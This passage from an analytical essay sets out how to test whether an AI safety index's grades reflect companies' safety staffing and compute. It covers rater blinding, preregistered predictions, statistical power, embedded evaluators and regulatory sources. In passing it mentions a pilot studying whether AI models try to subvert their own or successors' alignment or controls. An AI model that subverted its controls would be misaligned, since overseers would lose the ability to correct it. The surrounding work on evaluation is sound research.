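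The safety grades may also do better than KLD's ratings because they face an easier test. Chatterji and colleagues examined whether KLD's ratings predicted harm, so its strength ratings could fail even if KLD had described every pollution programme accurately. A resourcing grade only has to reflect how many people and chips a company assigns to safety, which it can do even if their work prevents very little.

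## What would a proper test of these grades require?

There are too few frontier AI developers to match the samples of hundreds of companies in the ESG studies. But the worst faults in the comparisons of safety grades so far, such as guessed headcounts and a panel that had read about the departures, come from data collection, and a better design could remove most of them.

### Decide what the grade should track

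A test could measure the amount or share of resources devoted to safety, define safety work narrowly or broadly, and count people or computing power, which gives eight possible targets. A researcher who compared a grade with all eight and reported the best match would have up to a 34% chance of finding a "significant" match by luck if the targets were unrelated. The targets overlap, so the real risk is lower, but it is still a good reason to name one main target in advance.

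For the Future of Life Institute's index, a sensible main target would be the number of full-time-equivalent technical staff whose main job is reducing extreme risks, counted on the day the institute stops collecting evidence. This is an amount, which suits the institute's absolute grading scales. Computing power should have its own grade. On a combined measure, a company like OpenAI in early 2024, with a well-known safety team that was short of chips, might get a middling grade that hid the shortage.

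The definition must also cover unclear cases before counting begins, such as which of the eight safety subteams and projects in OpenAI's 2026 survey answer to the Future of Life Institute belong in a narrow count. Computing power is harder to classify. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies track how they divide it among research activities, but notes that someone must first develop systems to classify its uses.

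### Give raters only the evidence on resources

A separate panel should then grade only resourcing. Its evidence sheets could cover team pages, job advertisements, published research, grants to outsiders and promises of computing power, but leave out strategies, benchmark scores and news of resignations. The organisers could also remove company names. Experts would still recognise some companies, so each rater should guess the names afterwards to show how well the anonymisation had worked.

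Raters should work alone, and the organisers should publish every grade. The Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades secret, which may protect raters from pressure, but labels such as "Rater A" would protect them almost as well. The institute concedes that letting experts choose their own weights can make their grades less consistent. Publishing the individual grades would show how much consistency is lost.

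Adding raters makes the average more reliable, with diminishing returns. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k raters when a single rater has reliability r:

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If r is 0.27, the combined reliability of four raters is about 0.6, rising to 0.75 with eight and 0.82 with twelve. The formula assumes that raters make independent mistakes, so twelve raters who have all absorbed the same opinion of Anthropic would be less reliable than it predicts.

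### Keep the criterion away from the panel

Someone other than the panel's organisers should collect the staffing figures, because companies have a strong incentive to give flattering numbers in the organisers' own survey. In the introduction to the *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025), the Future of Life Institute told companies that they could "showcase" their practices and that reviewers would consider their answers, so any staffing figure a company gives there reaches the people who grade it.

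An independent organisation could ask the same staffing question separately and keep the answers sealed until the panel has finished grading. It could also promise to publish only the correlation between grades and staff numbers, which might persuade companies that refuse to publish a number to answer. However, a rank correlation of exactly 1 would reveal how the companies rank by staff numbers, though not the size of any company's team.

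The organisation should count staff again six months later. Staff numbers usually change slowly, so a grade can predict next year's staffing just by reflecting this year's. A harder test is whether the grade improves on a forecast based on current headcount alone. KLD's ratings barely improved on forecasts based on past emissions.

### Write the predictions down first

Before each edition, whoever runs the test should publish a dated statement of what counts as an event, which grade should move, in which direction and by roughly how much. An event might be a net loss of at least a fifth of a company's narrow safety staff within six months. They should also specify which result would count against the grades, because otherwise it is too easy to explain away a grade that didn't fall.

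The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for the latest edition of its index on 3 June 2026. OpenAI's reorganization of its Preparedness work, its expanded monitoring and its dismissal of three safety researchers all came later, so anyone could still register predictions of how they will affect its grade in the next edition. But every reviewer will have read about them. Sealed staffing figures would allow a much better test. If a company lost a quarter of its safety researchers without any news coverage, and its grade fell before the figures were unsealed, the panel could not have been reacting to headlines about the departures.

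Combining several events can also avoid the limit on a permutation test with one affected company. Suppose three companies lose safety staff before three different editions, each covering nine companies. The test ranks each affected company's fall among the nine in that edition, with 1 for the largest, and adds the three ranks. There are 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 possible sets of ranks, and only 35 of them add up to seven or less, so a total of seven has a p-value of 35/729, or 4.8%. The affected companies could therefore have the largest, second-largest and fourth-largest falls in their respective editions, and the result would still be significant at the 5% level.

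The calculation assumes that all nine grades can fall. If only three can, as with the latest existential safety grades, there are only 27 possible sets. The affected company would have to have the largest fall all three times to reach a p-value of 3.7%.

### Separate resources from size and publicity

A good resourcing grade should correlate more strongly with the number of safety staff than with total employees or the volume of documents a company publishes. This is hard to test on real companies because those with more safety staff also tend to publish more. Suppose that grades correlate at 0.64 with safety staff and 0.40 with publication volume, and that staff and publication volume correlate at 0.5 with each other. A researcher would need about 90 companies to have a good chance of detecting that grades correlate more strongly with staff than with publication volume.

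An experiment with invented companies would avoid the shortage of real ones. The organisers could write eight dossiers, covering every combination of a large or small safety team, a large or small total workforce, and five or 50 pages of supporting documents. Every dossier would give the staffing figures, so the extra pages would add only length. Twenty raters grading all eight would produce 160 grades. If raters consistently gave the longer dossiers higher grades when the staffing was identical, they would be rewarding companies for publishing more.

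This experiment would show how raters respond to evidence. However, real companies seldom supply the staffing figures, and the experiment can't show whether what they publish instead is a good indicator of their staffing.

### Keep the scores as they were

The organisers should save each edition as a dated file with the numerical scores, the evidence and the list of indicators, and publish any correction beside the original. The Future of Life Institute could most easily improve its index by publishing a numerical score for every domain again, as it did in July 2025.

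Indicators will change as the technology does. Each time, the panel could grade the same evidence under both the old list and the new one, much as statisticians compare old and new baskets of goods when they revise a price index. The difference between the two grades would measure the effect of the new list. In July 2025, this comparison would have shown how much the new monitoring indicator lowered OpenAI's existential safety grade.

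### How many companies it would take

Errors in either measure make a real relationship look weaker, an effect known as *attenuation*:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the grade × reliability of the criterion)

Suppose the grades follow resourcing closely, with a true correlation of 0.8. If the grade has a reliability of 0.6 and the headcount 0.5, the expected observed correlation is 0.8 × √(0.6 × 0.5), or about 0.44. Nobody has measured either reliability, so both figures are guesses, but they are plausible for a small panel and a headcount based on vague profiles. A reader who saw 0.44 might conclude that the grades were mediocre, even though most of the shortfall from a perfect correlation came from measurement error.

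A sample also has to be large enough to distinguish 0.44 from zero. Researchers usually aim for 80% *power*, which means a four in five chance of getting a statistically significant result if the relationship is real. The approximate number of companies for a correlation r is

n = 3 + ((1.96 + 0.84) / arctanh r)²

where 1.96 comes from the 5% significance threshold and 0.84 from the 80% power. For 0.44 the answer is 39 independent companies.

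| Reliability of grade | Reliability of criterion | Expected correlation, if the true one is 0.8 | Companies needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.44 | 39 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.54 | 25 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 17 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 10 |

The institute grades nine companies, and with the first row's reliabilities, a study of that size would have about a 21% chance of a significant result. Even if grades tracked resourcing perfectly, the chance would be only about a third. An observed correlation of 0.44 among nine companies would be compatible with a true correlation for that measure anywhere from −0.32 to 0.85, before correcting for attenuation.

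Adding 30 smaller developers would not help much, because most of them probably have no safety team and would get an F. The study would then mainly confirm that a panel can distinguish companies like Anthropic from start-ups. Companies are also not fully independent, since researchers move between them and three of the Chinese developers signed the same industry commitments. Better measurement is more promising, but the last row of the table shows that even with perfect measures, the test would need one more company than the index has.

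### What repeated editions add

The institute has published 30 overall grades across four editions, for six, seven, eight and then nine companies. That total is effectively further from 39 than it looks, because most of the later grades repeat information in the earlier ones. For the six companies in the first edition, the institute's overall scores in July 2025 and July 2026 have a correlation of 0.91. Safety staffing probably persists in much the same way.

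If all nine companies had appeared in all four editions, and both grades and staffing had a correlation of 0.9 between any two editions, the 36 pairs of figures would be worth about

36 / (1 + 3 × 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 10.5

independent companies. Three extra rounds of grading would add the equivalent of one or two companies. The 0.91 also says less about reliability than it seems to, because mostly the same people graded both times and may have repeated their earlier opinions.

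Repeated editions of the index are more useful for studying change within each company. Comparing the change in a company's grade with the change in its safety staff removes the effect of anything that stays the same, such as its country, its reputation or a habit of secrecy. Subtracting the average change across all companies then removes the effect of anything that influenced them all equally, such as a stricter panel. The researcher can then see whether companies that added more safety staff than their rivals also improved their grades more.

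The drawback is that changes are noisier than levels. If a grade has a reliability of 0.9 and a correlation of 0.8 between editions, the reliability of the change is

(0.9 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.8) = 0.5

so half of the variation in changes is error. The method works best when staffing moves a lot, as it did at OpenAI in 2024. Researchers should also test for a delay of one edition, and say so in advance, because a panel that relies on published papers will notice a loss late. A grade could therefore rank companies correctly and still fail this test. It would be a fair guide to who has the most safety staff and a poor warning of a cut.

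### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outsiders could only estimate the criterion. That began to change in October 2026, when Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had begun to get employee-like access. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026).

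METR has already seen the kind of records a proper test would need. It spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It reviewed headcount and training compute and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR didn't need to separate safety staff from everyone else because it was studying acceleration, but a team with the same access could probably do so in a few days by applying a written definition of safety staff to the staff list.

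Publication is the harder part. Anthropic could redact anything non-public from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic announced narrower terms in October. It cannot veto publication and can demand redactions only in categories set beforehand. Сизов gives customer data, legally privileged material and model architectures as examples. METR may also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified. Older terms let Anthropic block all of Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), although it made no redactions.

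A count of safety researchers doesn't obviously belong in any of those three example categories. Computing power might be more difficult, because Anthropic describes information about it as commercially sensitive. When a British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), who runs Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused to hand over the missing material and accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". A percentage would reveal less to rivals than a total. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a snapshot of how the company allocates its computing power, and Anthropic expects outside evaluators to monitor such figures. Such a breakdown could become a good criterion if its categories separate safety research from other work and other companies adopt them.

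OpenAI's arrangements are less suitable. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes assessments of model alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems by Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, but doesn't give staffing or budgets. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people spending four months studying whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests.

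These projects are worthwhile, but they concern how models behave and how well OpenAI tests them. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the scheme falls short of the employee-level access that chief executive Sam Altman pledged in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported a similar complaint from many safety researchers. One term could still help a test of the grades, because it allows Apollo Research to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. If the pilot were extended to staffing and OpenAI withheld the records, outsiders might at least find out.

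A criterion also has to cover several companies in the same way. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* provides a precedent, since Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models during the same month. Adding a staffing question to the next such report would produce four comparable answers. Because these are the top four companies in the latest index, their answers would help with the comparisons readers most want, but would leave out the companies that might have no safety team.

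### Filings and regulators

Investors can sue over false statements in Anthropic's S-1, the public registration filing for its share offering, so the filing's numbers are more trustworthy than survey answers. American securities rules require companies to describe their workforce, including the number of employees, where this is material to understanding the business, but they don't require a count of safety staff. Accounting rules require a total for research and development, which can include safety spending without showing it separately.

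The filing is therefore most useful for calculating the share of employees who are safety researchers. It reports about 5,300 employees on 30 September, and an evaluator could divide its own count of safety researchers on that date by this total. Alphabet and Meta file comparable reports, but theirs also cover advertising, phones and much else besides AI.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring the right information. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter promise appropriate resources, including staff, money and computing power, for the people who manage systemic risks. The chapter sets no minimum, so "appropriate" is open to argument. Signatories report mainly to the EU's AI Office, which has confidentiality duties. Coverage is also incomplete because Meta refused to sign in 2025. The Future of Life Institute gives companies credit for signing,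 which is much easier to check than the resources they allocate.

Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting on how companies allocate computing power, perhaps published as totals for the whole industry. An industry total could not be used to check one company's grade against another's, but a regulator that held each company's figures could run a registered test itself and publish only the result.

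| Possible source | Safety staff | Safety computing power | Could the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Has seen headcount data, for a study of acceleration | Has seen training compute; allocation is on Anthropic's list of measurements | Probably for staff; less certain for computing power |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Outside the stated scope | Outside the stated scope | Apollo Research may explain limits on its work |
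| Anthropic's S-1 | Rules require only total employees | No requirement | Yes |
| EU AI Office | Covered by the code's promise on resources | Covered by the same promise | Mostly confidential; the office could publish a correlation |

METR is the best candidate to run the test for now because it already works inside Anthropic, has an agreement with OpenAI and has run one exercise across four companies. The AI Office could cover more developers and has legal powers to ask for information, but it would first have to decide that testing a private index was worth its time.

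### Objections to counting staff

Staffing is a poor proxy for safety, but that is no objection to testing whether a grade reflects resourcing. A correlation with headcount cannot show that a company with many safety researchers is safe. That would require separate evidence, such as how often the safety team's findings had delayed a release.

Automation is a more serious problem for headcounts. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If AI agents do much of the research, a team of 30 could do more this year than a team of 40 did last year. Chan and colleagues treat a drop in the number of researchers as a possible sign of automation, so a smaller safety team would no longer be clear evidence of a cut.

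Automation can also hide a decline in safety's share of a developer's work. Wren, the invented developer, has 30 safety researchers among 300 technical staff. Suppose that AI triples the output of the other 270 but raises the safety team's by only half. Measured in last year's labour, Wren now has the equivalent of 45 people on safety and 810 on everything else. Safety's effective share has dropped from 10% to about 5%, although the headcount hasn't changed.

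Such an uneven boost is plausible. Chan and colleagues suggest that safety research may be harder to speed up because its results are harder to measure. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of METR's evidence came from tasks with clear answers. However, METR's estimate covers all of Anthropic's research and doesn't show how much the safety teams gained.

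The best response is to count both people and computing power, including the computing power that runs AI agents on safety work. Companies could also survey safety teams and other teams separately about how much AI speeds them up, as Chan and colleagues recommend. Self-reports are a crude measure, but they would show whether the gap between the teams was widening. Counting people is still useful because someone has to understand the automated research well enough to notice when it goes wrong, and a company with very few safety staff may be unable to do that.

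Companies may also relabel employees as safety staff once the headcount affects their reputation. For example, a company could give an engineer who improves a chatbot's answers the title "model behaviour safety" engineer. Using the headcount only to test the grades, and never to award them, would weaken this incentive but not remove it, because companies know that newspapers will report a published headcount however the index uses it.

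An evaluator with inside access can check for relabelling by sampling. If Larch reports 120 safety staff, but 30 are really product engineers with new titles, an evaluator who picks 20 names at random and checks what each person did last month has less than a one in 500 chance of picking none of the 30. Time records would be harder to fake than titles. Chan and colleagues propose software that tracks how researchers divide their hours, but they acknowledge that it raises privacy concerns, and many employees would reasonably object to it. Twenty short interviews are less intrusive and would catch any relabelling large enough to change a company's rank by much.
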